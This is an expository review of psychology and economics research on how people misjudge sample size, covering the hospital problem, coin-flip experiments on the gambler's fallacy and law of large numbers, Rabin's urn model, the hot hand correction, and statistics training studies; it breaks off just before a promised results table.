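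Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also reviewed 35 studies that measured people's use of single samples in other ways, such as asking how confident they were in an estimate. Sample size usually had a medium to large effect, and people largely ignored it in only four studies. One of the four, by Evans and Dusoir, used a coin problem with 24 questions. Of the 48 people who took part, 22 ignored sample size in nearly all the questions and 15 used it in nearly all. In another of the four, by Evans and Pollard, people judged the odds that a population's mean IQ was above or below 100. Sample size affected their answers when they saw the scores as blocks of numbers, but not when they saw them as bar graphs.

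The review left out experiments in which sample size and proportion changed together unsystematically, because their effects would be hard to separate. The urn problem shows this difficulty, since its two samples differ in both size and proportion. Two people each draw one sample, and one gets 4 red balls out of 5 while the other gets 12 out of 20. Most people trust the smaller sample more because its proportion is more extreme. Knowing that larger samples are more accurate does not tell them how to weigh the two results against each other.

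The two versions of the hospital problem are also hard to separate mathematically. In the smaller hospital, the probability that more than 60% of the babies born on one day are boys is 15%, and the expected share of such days in a year is also 15%. Anyone who can answer the question for one day could therefore answer the original problem by treating the year as 365 separate days. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer acknowledge this but say that people do not commonly do it. On their account, then, people know something useful but fail to apply it when the question mentions a year.

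### Drawing the wrong distribution

When asked about average height, people drew the same sampling distribution for every sample size, and it was too flat even for the smallest sample. They expected the averages to vary too much, whereas the law of small numbers predicts that people will expect too little variation.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer suggest that participants mistakenly drew a frequency distribution of individual men's heights instead of a distribution of group averages. This would explain both errors, because individual heights vary more than averages do, and they vary about as much in small groups as in large ones.

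In 1994, Sedlmeier used a problem about the heights of Israeli soldiers to test whether people confuse sampling distributions with frequency distributions. One group of 55 people drew sampling distributions of average height for samples of 20 and 200 soldiers. Another 56 people drew frequency distributions of individual heights for samples of the same sizes. The median drawings were practically identical in all four cases, as expected if people confuse the two kinds of distribution. Sample size should not affect the spread of individual heights, but the distributions of average height should have been narrower than those of individual heights by a factor of about 4.5 for samples of 20 and 14 for samples of 200, the square roots of the sample sizes.

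Pollatsek and Boyce found a similar confusion in people's memories. They asked participants to answer a problem about the averages of many samples and then recall it. Of the 21 who had answered wrongly, 11 remembered the problem as being about the values in one sample, and only 3 correctly remembered it as being about many averages.

These results weaken the evidence for representativeness from the drawings. If people thought they were drawing individual heights, the fact that their drawings did not change with sample size does not show that they expect averages of 10 and 1,000 men to vary equally. This confusion is a less convincing explanation of answers to the hospital problem, because people are told that the percentage varies from day to day and are asked to count days. Most of Rubel's pupils also justified their answer with equal ratios.

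People can also do better when they handle physical objects. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found one study, by Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards (1968), in which people constructed sampling distributions that did change with sample size. The study used poker chips and samples of only three, five and eight.

### What happens when the answers or the wording change

Reagan (1989) examined the effect of offering "about the same" as an answer. Among students without training in statistics, 43% chose the smaller hospital and 49% answered "about the same". When Reagan removed that option and made students choose a hospital, 75% chose correctly.

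Guessing could explain most of this rise, so it does not show that most of the students already knew the answer. If the 49% had guessed between the two hospitals, half of them would have been right, and the total would have risen to about 68%. The actual figure was a little higher, so some students may have leaned towards the smaller hospital without being sure that the difference was worth mentioning. The score expected from guessing is also 50% with two answers, compared with 33% with three, so Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer kept two-answer studies out of their main comparison. The one-day question still had an advantage in Evans and Dusoir's results, but a smaller one than in the studies with three answers.

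Pollatsek and Boyce had considered the distinction between one sample and many before Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer did, and decided that it did not explain their results. They thought that people have only a partial understanding of sample size, which amounts to a rule that "bigger is better". This rule gives the right answer when people are asked which post office had an average closer to the national one, but the wrong answer when they are asked which had more extreme averages, because they still choose the larger sample.

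The answers to the two post office questions do not show which explanation is right, because the questions differ in two ways. One is about closeness on a single day, and the other is about extreme results over a year. A better comparison would change only one of these features. Evans and Dusoir's versions of the hospital problem come closer, because both use the same threshold of more than 60% boys. In the one-day version, 85% chose the smaller hospital, although "bigger is better" would have led them to the larger one. The rule also does not explain why most people in the original study answered "about the same".

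People also attend to sample size more when a question concerns results near the middle of a distribution than when it concerns extreme ones, as Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer accept. They add that researchers seem to have tested this only in problems about many samples. A single difference between questions is therefore unlikely to explain all the findings.

Another weakness of the post office question about a year is that the days it asks about would be very rare at either office. Suppose that men's heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, which is rather high. An average of 6 feet among 25 men would then be 3.8 standard errors above the national average, and post office A would have one such day about every 40 years. Post office B would practically never have one. In nearly every year neither would have any, so a participant could sensibly say that there was no reason to expect a difference.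 Some of the wrong answers may therefore reflect a realistic view of how rare such days are. The hospital problem does not have this weakness, because days with more than 60% boys would be common at both hospitals.

Jones and Harris (1982) found no difference between the two kinds of question when people compared three sample sizes. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer report this as evidence against their own view. In the same experiments, 94% of participants took sample size into account in a simple problem about falling balls. Handling the apparatus beforehand roughly doubled the share of correct answers to the other questions.

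### Is the belief about single samples really an intuition?

People who answer questions about one sample correctly may still have to work the answer out. Lem (2015) tested this using the common distinction between intuitive thinking, which is fast and takes little effort, and analytic thinking, which is slower and depends on working memory. Having to keep something else in mind should therefore make people do worse if they answer by analysis, but not if they answer by intuition.

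Lem carried out two studies, using this method and priming, and found no evidence that people have the intuition Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer describe. People may still have it, since an extra memory task, for instance, may be too easy to interfere with their reasoning. Lem discusses several possible explanations for the results.

*Relative Insensitivity to Sample Sizes in Judgments of Frequency Distributions* (2022) poses a more serious challenge. In many earlier studies, the same people judged both small and large samples, so the difference was hard to miss. In this paper's six experiments, different people saw different sample sizes. Participants were only slightly more confident in results from samples 50, 100 or even 400 times as large, and they were similarly confident in results from 30 and 3,000 observations.

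This is a large error in the kind of judgement that Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer thought people could handle. Suppose a survey finds 60% support for a proposal, and we want to know whether a majority really supports it. If the survey asked 30 people, 60% is about one standard error above one half, and chance could easily produce it, whereas if it asked 3,000, the same result is 11 standard errors above.

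The way a study presents sample sizes is only part of the explanation, because people sometimes use sample size even when each person sees only one size. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's review includes an experiment by Kunda and Nisbett (1986) in which participants predicted which of two people would do better at something. Some participants judged both small and large samples of behaviour, and others judged only one size. In two comparisons concerning abilities, the effect of sample size was 0.59 and 0.74 when the same people judged both sizes, and 0.42 and 0.61 when different people did. These figures are differences between transformed correlations, and 0.5 counts as large. In a third comparison, sample size made almost no difference in either design. People may find it easier to see that one occasion is too few than to see how much 3,000 observations improve on 30.

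Participants in *Relative Insensitivity to Sample Sizes in Judgments of Frequency Distributions* became more sensitive to sample size when the researchers also gave them the result of a statistical test. The test had already combined sample size with the size of the difference, so participants did not have to.

In *The role of sample size in sample evaluation*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1979) found that people can judge larger samples to be more accurate, but seem to judge size by the fraction of the population sampled rather than the number of observations. They may even prefer a smaller sample because it covers a larger fraction of the population, although it gives a less accurate estimate.

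For example, a poll of 100 people in a town of 1,000 covers 10% of the population, and a poll of 1,000 people in a city of a million covers 0.1%. If opinion is evenly divided, the standard error is about 4.7 percentage points in the town and 1.6 points in the city. Someone who judges a poll by the fraction of the population it covers will trust the town's poll more, although its typical error is three times as large. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer think that Bar-Hillel's data only partly support this explanation, because the results of some of her problems do not fit it.

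### Common ground

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer dispute the claim that people have no intuition about sample size, but agree that people do badly at the original hospital problem. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions lead people to take sample size into account. Bishop and colleagues write that people usually understand that sample size does not change the expected mean, but tend not to appreciate how strongly it affects the standard error. Someone can know that 3,000 observations are better than 30 without realizing that the standard error is ten times smaller.

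Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer suggest that people lack this understanding because they rarely need it. In daily life, people often estimate an average from what they have seen, and older people have more experience to draw on. But hardly anyone takes repeated samples of the same size and compares their averages. Even some nineteenth-century pioneers of systematic experiments, such as the agriculturist James Johnston and the physicist Gustav Radicke, seem to have had no feeling for how averages vary from sample to sample.

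If lack of experience is the problem, watching repeated samples might help. Sedlmeier tried a simple form of this, mainly to check whether people failed at questions about many samples because they did not understand them. Participants watched a computer draw samples, calculate each sample's mean or proportion, and place several of these results as points in a sampling distribution. Nobody said the task was hard to understand. Participants then answered the hospital problem and two similar ones, and got 39% right. A second group, which only watched the computer draw a sample and calculate its result, got 73% right on the corresponding questions about one sample.

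The 39% is only slightly above the median of 33% in earlier studies. Each group had just 11 people, and no comparable group answered the questions without a demonstration. The program also showed samples of only one size, so participants never saw the points draw closer together as the samples grew.

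## Bets on coin flips and the models of how people misjudge samples

Many participants in the studies of sampling distributions may have misunderstood which distribution the question was about. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) asked simpler questions about coin flips that a computer had already simulated, and paid people more for better answers. On average, participants committed the gambler's fallacy and greatly overestimated the chance of extreme results in a thousand flips. But their estimates for the number of heads in ten flips were fairly accurate, which is hard to reconcile with a general belief that small samples resemble their population.

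### The questions and the payments

The computer simulated a million sets of ten flips and a million sets of a thousand. For the second experiment, it also simulated a million sets of a million flips. Participants knew the coin was fair. They estimated, for example, what percentage of the ten-flip sets contained exactly four heads.

The participants were 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh in the first experiment and 308 students at Berkeley in the second. Better answers improved their chances of winning prizes, but the incentive was weak. In the second experiment, participants earned an average of $2.81 from each group of questions about streaks, and would have earned $2.86 by answering 50% every time.

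### Heads after a run of heads

In some questions, participants estimated what percentage of the sets that began with a run of heads had another head on the next flip. The correct answer is always about 50%, but the average estimate fell as the run grew longer.

| Questions | Average estimate after 1 head | After 9 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, sets of ten, all participants | 46% | 32% |
| Experiment 1, without 35 people who seemed confused | 48% | 37% |
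| Experiment 2, sets of ten | 45% | 35% |
| Experiment 2, sets of a thousand | 44% | 37% |
| Experiment 2, sets of a million | 44% | 38% |

Individual students differed widely from these averages. In the second experiment, the median answer was 50% for every length of run, and 44% of the students answered 50% to every question about streaks. Of the other 171 students, two-thirds never answered above 50%, and none consistently answered 50% or above. The gambler's fallacy was therefore the most common error, but many students made no error that needed correcting.

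The students made the same error when the flips were not consecutive. They estimated the chance that a randomly chosen flip was a head, given that one, two or five other randomly chosen flips from the same set were heads. For sets of ten, the average answers were 46%, 41% and 37%, almost the same as after unbroken runs of those lengths. The answers for sets of a thousand and a million were nearly identical, although two flips chosen at random from a million are usually hundreds of thousands of flips apart.

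In the second experiment, participants also saw the start of a sequence and bet on whether the next flip would be heads or tails. Each additional tail relative to heads made them 3 percentage points more likely to bet on heads. In the first experiment, the increase was only 1 point and was not statistically significant.

### The effect of the answer categories

To learn what people believed about whole samples, Benjamin and colleagues asked them to divide 100% among categories such as "0 to 4 heads", "5 heads" and "6 to 10 heads". The number of categories had a large effect on the answers. The true probability of exactly five heads in ten flips is 25%, and participants gave these average estimates:

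| Number of categories | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (each number of heads separately) | 20% | 28% |
| 5 | 28% | 32% |
| 3 | 36% | 33% |
| 2 (five heads, or anything else) | 39% | 34% |

People seem to lean towards giving every category an equal share of the probability, which is 9% with eleven categories but 50% with two, so they judge the same outcome more likely when there are fewer alternatives. When participants judged each of the eleven outcomes in a separate question, their average estimates added up to 345% in the first experiment and 165% in the second.

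This matters for the older evidence on sample size neglect, because Kahneman and Tversky also used eleven categories in 1972, and most of the extreme ones had tiny true probabilities. People who tend to give every category an equal share will overestimate such categories, whatever they believe about samples. Benjamin and colleagues repeated the 1972 questions and again found that estimates hardly changed with sample size. But they could not tell from those questions alone whether people overestimated extreme results or merely spread their answers too evenly.

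### Ten flips and a thousand flips

They dealt with this problem by choosing categories that were about equally likely. Leaning towards equal shares then causes little error, so any large error probably reflects a mistaken belief about the flips.

| | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads in ten flips** | 0–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7–10 |
| True probability | 17% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 17% |
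| Estimate, experiment 1 | 18% | 22% | 28% | 18% | 14% |
| Estimate, experiment 2 | 16% | 18% | 32% | 18% | 16% |
| **Heads in a thousand flips** | 0–487 | 488–496 | 497–503 | 504–512 | 513–1,000 |
| True probability | 21.5% | 20% | 18% | 20% | 21.5% |
| Estimate | 26% | 12.5% | 21% | 13.5% | 27% |

For ten flips, participants' estimates were close to the true probabilities. The probability of four, five or six heads is 66%, and the average estimates added up to 68% in both experiments. But participants overestimated the probability of exactly five heads, especially in the second experiment. Benjamin and colleagues call this exact representativeness, a tendency to overestimate how often a sample matches the expected proportion exactly or almost exactly.

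People expected only slightly too many sets of ten flips to have four to six heads, but many thought a head was less likely after other heads. If they simply believed that small samples resemble their population, they should have overestimated the number of such sets by far more. The law of small numbers therefore affected their forecasts of the next flip much more than their estimates for the whole set.

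For a thousand flips, participants overestimated the extremes as well as the middle. About half overestimated both extreme categories and about half overestimated the middle one, but only 5% did both. Errors were much larger for other categories. On average, participants thought 550 or more heads would occur in about 30% of sets, while the true figure is about 0.1%. A bias towards giving each category an equal share is unlikely to explain an error this large. Even when participants judged a ten-flip outcome with a true probability of 0.1% on its own, their average estimate was at most 18% in the first experiment and 4% in the second.

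Another question completely avoids the problem of a preference for equal shares. Exactly 910 heads in a thousand flips is about nine times as likely as 911 or more, though both are practically impossible. The students gave an average of 7.5% to exactly 910 heads and 13.5% to 911 or more. A preference for equal shares could bring the two estimates closer together but could not reverse their order.

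Benjamin and colleagues attribute these errors to non-belief in the law of large numbers, the tendency to underestimate how closely a very large sample will match its population. The evidence for a million flips is weaker. With three equally likely categories, the students' estimates were essentially correct on average, although only 14% of the students gave roughly equal figures. With five equally likely categories, the students again overestimated the middle category and both extreme ones.

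Sample size neglect therefore looks less uniform than it did in 1972. People judge fairly well how much the share of heads varies in ten flips, but they expect it to vary far too much in a thousand. If this is right, an aid that shows only small samples would not address the larger error.

### Rabin's urn

Matthew Rabin had earlier built a mathematical model of the law of small numbers in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (2000; published in a journal in 2002). He imagined a person who thinks of coin flips as draws without replacement from a small urn. Each head drawn leaves fewer heads in the urn, so the person thinks a tail becomes more likely.

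Suppose the urn has eight balls. For a fair coin, the person imagines four heads and four tails. After one head, three of the remaining seven balls are heads, so he puts the chance of a second head at 3/7, or 43%, instead of 50%. This is the gambler's fallacy. In general, if the urn has N balls and a proportion θ are heads, he puts the chance of a second head at

(θN − 1)/(N − 1)

The larger the urn, the closer this comes to the correct answer, θ. To keep the mathematics manageable, Rabin assumed that the person imagines a fresh urn after every two draws.

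Now suppose the person does not know whether the coin is fair or lands heads 75% of the time. For the 75% coin, he imagines six heads and two tails. The coin lands heads twice.

| | Chance of two heads with the 75% coin | With the fair coin | Odds in favour of the 75% coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/16 | 2.25 to 1 |
| Eight-ball urn | 6/8 × 5/7 = 30/56 | 4/8 × 3/7 = 12/56 | 2.5 to 1 |

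The person underestimates the chance of two heads with either coin, but the error is larger for the fair one, because taking out a head removes a quarter of the heads from the fair coin's urn and only a sixth from the other coin's urn. After seeing two heads in a row, he is therefore too confident that the coin favours heads. With an urn of four balls, his odds that it favours heads would be 3 to 1.

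This is how one belief can lead a person to underestimate the chance that a short run of heads will continue, yet overestimate that chance for a slightly longer run. If the two coins were equally likely at the start, the chance of a second head after the first is 65%, but the person expects only 60% because he thinks a tail is due. After two heads, the chance of a third is 67.3%, but he expects 67.9% because he has become too sure that he has the 75% coin.

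The second error is tiny here, but Rabin gives an example in which it is larger. In it, one financial analyst in seven always succeeds, one in seven always fails, and the other five succeed half the time. An investor treats each analyst's results as draws from an urn of four balls, and has estimated how common each type is by watching four results from each of many analysts. After one success, he puts the chance of another at 56%, when it should be 64%. After two successes he says 80% instead of 72%, and after three, 84% instead of 81%.

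A person with this belief also sees differences in skill where there are none. Suppose that every analyst succeeds half the time, and an investor sees two years of results from each. Half the analysts will have one good year and one bad year. An investor who treats each analyst's results as draws without replacement from an eight-ball urn expects this from 4/7 of average analysts, but from only 3/7 of analysts who succeed 25% or 75% of the time. The observed share is halfway between those figures, so he concludes that only half the analysts are average, a quarter succeed 75% of the time, and a quarter succeed 25% of the time.

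An experiment by Colin Camerer (1987), which Rabin describes, provides some evidence of such overreaction. Business students who had taken statistics courses traded assets whose value depended on which of two urns a sample came from. One urn had twice as many red balls as black, and the other had the reverse. The students knew the contents of both urns and saw three draws. When two of the three balls were red, for example, market behaviour exaggerated the probability that the sample came from the mostly red urn. Fifty rounds of experience did not remove the error.

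### Where the models fail

Camerer's results do not fit the urn model neatly. The model predicts the greatest overreaction when all three balls are the same colour, but he found no significant overreaction in that case. The market overreacted when the sample exactly matched the proportions of one of the urns, which looks more like exact representativeness.

The two-draw urn also gives the wrong pattern for long runs. A person who imagines a fresh urn after every second flip should return to an estimate of 50% after two heads, four heads and so on, but participants in the coin-flip experiments gave lower and lower estimates as the run grew.

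Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos proposed a smoother model in 2010. In it, each earlier head makes a head seem less likely on the next flip, but the effect fades as the earlier flip recedes into the past. For a fair coin, the person puts the chance of a head at (1 + q)/2, where

q = −α(δy₁ + δ²y₂ + δ³y₃ + …)

Here y₁ is the latest flip, y₂ the one before it, and so on, with 1 for a head and −1 for a tail. The number α sets the strength of the gambler's fallacy, and δ sets how slowly the effect of earlier flips fades. From older data, Rabin and Vayanos estimated α at about 0.2 and δ at about 0.7. With these values, the person puts the chance of a head at 43% after one head, 35% after three and 28% after nine. Benjamin and colleagues found a weaker fallacy, with estimates of α between 0.02 and 0.16.

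Neither model fits the answers about flips from random places in a set. If the effect fades with distance, a head should have almost no influence on a flip several hundred thousand places away. Both models also imply that the fallacy works backwards. Someone who expects every short stretch to balance should think that a flip was probably a tail if the flips after it were heads. When participants in the first experiment bet on an earlier flip while they could see the later ones, they showed no sign of this belief. However, the bets were noisy, and the difference between forward and backward bets was not statistically significant.

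Doubt that every set came from a fair coin might explain why the students expected more extreme results in a thousand flips, but not why they lowered their estimates for another randomly chosen flip after seeing several heads from a set. Someone who suspects that some coins favour heads and others favour tails should take those heads as a sign that the set contains many heads, and raise his estimate.

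Participants' answers also contradicted each other. They thought a run of nine heads was followed by a tail about twice as often as by another head. Nine heads followed by a tail is one of ten ways to get exactly nine heads in ten flips. If each of the other nine ways is at least as common, nine heads should be at least 20 times as common as ten. The true ratio is 10. But when participants divided 100% among the eleven possible numbers of heads, they rated nine heads only 1.6 times as likely as ten in the second experiment and 2.3 times in the first. The large number of categories probably explains part of this gap. Still, even the true ratio, which fits their fairly accurate beliefs about ten flips, is only half of what their answers about runs imply.

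Benjamin and colleagues conclude that no single consistent theory of how the coin behaves, even a false one, can account for all the answers. People seem to approach each kind of question differently, so training that corrects their expectations about the next flip may not change their beliefs about large samples.

### Drawing too little from data

Rabin's imaginary investor reads too much into a few results. Many experiments have found the opposite error, which Ward Edwards and other psychologists of the 1960s called conservatism. In these experiments, people see draws from one of two containers, judge which one was used, and change their minds less than they should. In a 2019 survey of such studies, Daniel Benjamin called this by far the more common error.

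Non-belief in the law of large numbers can explain some of this conservatism. Suppose a coin lands heads 550 times in a thousand flips. This is strong evidence that the coin favours heads, since a fair coin would give at least 550 heads only once in about a thousand sets. Someone who thinks a fair coin does so 30% of the time will hardly be impressed. (Some readers of charts also discount large datasets.)

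Griffin and Tversky found in 1992 that people judge a coin's bias mainly by the proportion of heads in the sample, much as they judge the urn of red and white balls by the proportion of each color drawn. People can therefore overreact to a small sample with an extreme proportion and underreact to a large sample with a moderate one. Benjamin and colleagues consider these results consistent with both the law of small numbers and non-belief in the law of large numbers.

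But people also make both errors, overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence, when they see only one draw. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) argue that people usually know which conclusion the evidence supports but are unsure how much it should change their minds, so they treat all evidence as if it were closer to medium strength. The single-draw experiments in Benjamin's survey could not reveal overreaction to weak evidence, because the more likely result always had a probability of at least 60%.

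Augenblick and colleagues tested how people respond to weaker evidence, using two decks of cards. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had more diamonds than spades. A computer chose one of the decks with equal probability, and 500 participants saw one card from the chosen deck and estimated the chance that the card came from each deck. If 55% of the cards in the green deck are spades and 55% of those in the purple deck are diamonds, seeing a spade should raise the probability of the green deck from 50% to 55%.

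They measure the strength of evidence, S, by the logarithm of the odds that it gives. For a correct answer of p, S is ln(p/(1 − p)). In their data, people acted on average as if the strength were

0.88 × S^0.76

This curve implies roughly the following answers:

| Correct probability | Answer implied by the curve |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 83% |

People treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was, though the error was small in percentage points. They began to underreact at about 64%, which fits the conservatism found in older experiments that used stronger evidence.

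The law of small numbers cannot explain why people overreact to a single weak signal. In Rabin's model, a person makes no mistake about the first ball, because nothing has yet left the urn. This overreaction must therefore have a different cause from overreaction to two heads in a row, even if both make someone too confident.

The pattern also appeared outside the card task. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and financial markets moved too much when the outcome was a long way off and the day's news was weak evidence of it, and generally too little near the end.

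An earlier version of the paper reports two findings that bear more directly on sample size and training. In an additional test, Augenblick and colleagues varied the number of signals, and people gave too little weight to that number. In the main test, people with more experience of the task made smaller errors in both directions, but the experiment did not test transfer to other tasks.

In a more recent model, presented by Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, people first simplify a problem and then process the evidence imprecisely. The model predicts overreaction in complex environments. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes that people start by assuming that evidence has a typical strength, and adjust that assumption too little because they overlook some features of the problem. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and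 Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that people mostly underreact in experiments like the card task but mostly overreact when they forecast economic figures.

### Lotteries, courts and baseball

The gambler's fallacy also appears when people have more at stake than a small prize. Rabin describes two studies of lotteries in which players choose a three-digit number. In one, Clotfelter and Cook (1993) followed 52 winning numbers in Maryland. Three days after a number won, bets on it had typically fallen to 64% of their earlier level, and after 12 weeks they were back to 93%. Maryland paid a fixed prize, so avoiding a recent winner cost players nothing.

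In New Jersey's lottery, the winners shared a fixed part of the money bet, so an unpopular number paid more. Terrell (1994) found that numbers that won again within a week paid an average of $349, compared with $260 for numbers that had not won in the previous eight weeks. This implies that about 25% fewer people than usual bet on a number that had won within the past week. Only eight winning numbers repeated that soon, but payouts were also above average for numbers that repeated within two, three and eight weeks.

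Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied refugee asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*. In all three groups, making one decision made people less likely to make the same decision in the next case, for reasons unrelated to that case's merits. For instance, a judge who has just granted asylum may think that two deserving applicants in a row are unlikely and look at the next one more sceptically.

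The effect was stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced decision-makers and when incentives for accuracy were weaker. Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which an average case looks worse after a good one. The weaker effect among experienced people suggests that practice may help, but those who stay in such jobs may have differed from the start.

### The hot hand and three coin flips

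Basketball players and fans often believe in a "hot hand", meaning that a player who has made several shots in a row is more likely to make the next. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded that this belief was an illusion. The law of small numbers could explain it, because people who expect too few streaks from chance will look for a cause when an ordinary streak occurs.

The main test involved 26 college players, most of whom took 100 shots from a distance where they were likely to make about half. On average, the players made 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses in a row. The difference was not statistically significant.

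Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, showed that this comparison is biased against the hot hand. In their example, someone flips a fair coin three times and writes down the result of each flip that follows a head. He then calculates the share of heads among those results.

| Sequence | Flips written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
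| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them give a share. The average of the six shares is 2.5/6, or 5/12, which is less than one half, even though the coin has no tendency to change sides. Four of the eight written flips in the table are heads. The average is too low because every sequence counts equally, even though sequences in which heads cluster together contribute more flips. For example, HHH contributes two heads but counts the same as HTH, which contributes one tail.

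The same thing happens with shots. A player with a constant 50% chance who takes 100 shots should, on average, seem to do about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The players in the 1985 study did 3 points better after three hits. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's success rate and number of shots, the difference rose to 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. They could make the comparison for 25 players, and 19 of them shot better after hits once the correction was applied. A second test, which compared each player's record with random rearrangements of the same hits and misses, gave similar results. Corrected differences in other shooting studies ranged from 4 to 18 points.

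The hot hand in basketball is therefore no longer a good example of people seeing patterns in noise. Players and coaches may still exaggerate it or see it when it is absent, as Miller and Sanjurjo accept. The correction does not make the gambler's fallacy correct in the coin-flip experiments, because those questions concerned all the sets that began with a given run, and about half of those sets continued with a head.

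Miller and Sanjurjo suggest that the bias may help explain why the gambler's fallacy persists. Someone who watches many short sequences and remembers the share of heads after a head in each, but not how many flips that share was based on, will conclude that heads follow heads less than half the time. A student who watches a computer produce short sequences of flips could draw the same false conclusion, unless the program also adds up the flips from all the sequences.

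## Teaching the rule in words, with examples and games

A teacher can tell students that larger samples are more accurate instead of waiting for them to notice it in repeated draws. Short lessons like this improve people's answers to everyday problems, and some of the improvement lasts for weeks. A sampling aid is worth using only if it does better than such a lesson or adds something to it. However, the experiments on these lessons mostly tested whether people had become more cautious about small samples, not whether they knew how much results vary from one sample to the next.

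### Where people already use sample size

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, thought that lessons should work because people already have a rough version of the rule. If a man says he can't understand why all nine of his grandchildren are boys, most listeners will agree that this needs explaining. If he says the same about three grandchildren, the remark sounds odd, because it could so easily be chance. (The probabilities are 1 in 512 and 1 in 8.)

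People apply the rule to some subjects and not to others. Nisbett and colleagues expected them to use it mainly when they can easily see what the evidence is a sample of, when chance clearly plays a part, and when their culture treats the subject as a matter of chance, as with gambling and sport.

In one experiment, 46 students imagined exploring an unknown island. Each read about one, three or 20 examples of various things and estimated how common their properties were. When one piece of "floridium", an invented chemical element, conducted electricity, the most common answer was that all floridium would. Students generalised much less from one obese member of a tribe, and their estimates of how many of the tribe's men were obese rose with the number of obese men in the sample. This difference is reasonable, since pieces of an element are nearly all alike and people's weights are not. However,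 sample size had no statistically significant effect on estimates about the colour of a new bird.

In another experiment, students read about David, who has to choose between two colleges. His friends at the small college like it, and his friends at the Ivy League university have many complaints. He visits each for a day and gets the opposite impression. Of the students who read this version, 74% recommended the Ivy League university, favoring David's one-day impressions over his friends' long experience. In a second version, David chose what to see on his visits by dropping a pencil on a list of classes and activities. Only 56% recommended the Ivy League university, and the share who commented on the amount of evidence rose from 35% to 56%. Random selection made David's visits better evidence, because it is less likely to be biased, but it also reminded readers that he had seen only a sample.

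Experience with a subject may have a similar effect. The same students chose an explanation for why football players who do very well at a tryout often turn out to be ordinary. Among those who had played team sports, 56% chose the explanation that the players had done unusually well that day, compared with 35% of the others. In a version about actors at an audition, the figures were 59% for students with acting experience and 29% for the rest. The football difference was not significant at the 5% level. Experienced students may also only have heard such explanations more often.

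Nisbett and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jepson, Krantz and Nisbett, in which 41% of answers to problems about things like abilities and achievements used statistical ideas, compared with only 12% of answers to problems about personal impressions. They concede that some people with statistical training might not think a statistical answer is appropriate for problems about personal impressions. Someone who chooses a class because he enjoyed the first session may be right to trust his own taste over a survey of strangers.

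### The gumball lesson

If people have the rule but often fail to use it, an abstract lesson might improve their answers on many topics. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested this with 347 adults and high school students from New Jersey, in groups of four to six. They randomly chose which training each group received.

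The rule training began with four pages about populations, samples and the law of large numbers, using an urn of gumballs, 70% blue and 30% red, as the example. The experimenter then drew four samples of one gumball, four of four and four of 25 from a real glass urn with the same proportions, returning the gumballs after each sample and writing on a blackboard how far its percentage of blue was from 70%. On average, a single gumball is off by 42 percentage points, a sample of four by about 19 and a sample of 25 by about 7. With only four samples of each size, the larger samples could have been further off on average than the smaller ones, but by luck this never happened.

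The urn was a kind of hand-operated sampling aid. But participants had already read what the draws would show, and no group had only the pages or only the urn. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the draws contributed.

The example training used three written problems, each followed by a worked answer:

- A law firm hires two graduates of little-known law schools, both do well, and a partner concludes that such graduates are as good as any. The answer explains that two people are too few.
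- A ballet director finds that dancers who were brilliant at their auditions usually turn out to be only somewhat better than the rest. An audition is a small sample of a dancer's movements, so a brilliant one is often partly luck.
- A student finds that 68% of 110 baseball players improved after getting married, and a baseball official dismisses this because he thinks marriage is a distraction. The answer sides with the student because his sample is large.

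The last answer is too strong. If each player were equally likely to improve or not, 68% would be almost four standard errors above the expected 50%, so chance is a poor explanation. But players may also improve with age and practice, and a large sample does not rule that out. The answer also encourages people to trust fairly small samples, despite the lesson's purpose, by calling samples of 25 "very good estimates of the population". Nearly one in five samples of 25 from this urn would be off by 14 percentage points or more.

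Some participants received both kinds of training, which took about 25 minutes. Another group read only a one-sentence definition of the law of large numbers and a brief example about opinion polls. This condition tested whether a reminder of the rule, with a hint that it might be useful, would be enough. A control group had no training.

### The test problems and the results

Everyone then had 80 minutes to write answers to 18 problems. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each. He loses on the left and wins on the right, and decides that an old man who has played them for years was wrong to recommend the left. Some problems, like this one, involved an obvious random device. Others concerned measurable things such as car repairs, or personal impressions, as in the problem about David's choice of college.

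Fong and colleagues scored 15 of the problems on a three-point scale. An answer got 1 if it mentioned no statistical idea, for instance if it said only that the old man might be lying. It got 2 if it mentioned luck or chance but used the idea vaguely or wrongly, and 3 if it used a statistical idea well, for instance by pointing out that Keith had played far fewer times than the old man. One coder scored all the answers without knowing who had received which training. In a check on 300 answers, four coders agreed exactly on 86%.

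The last column of this table is the product of the other two.
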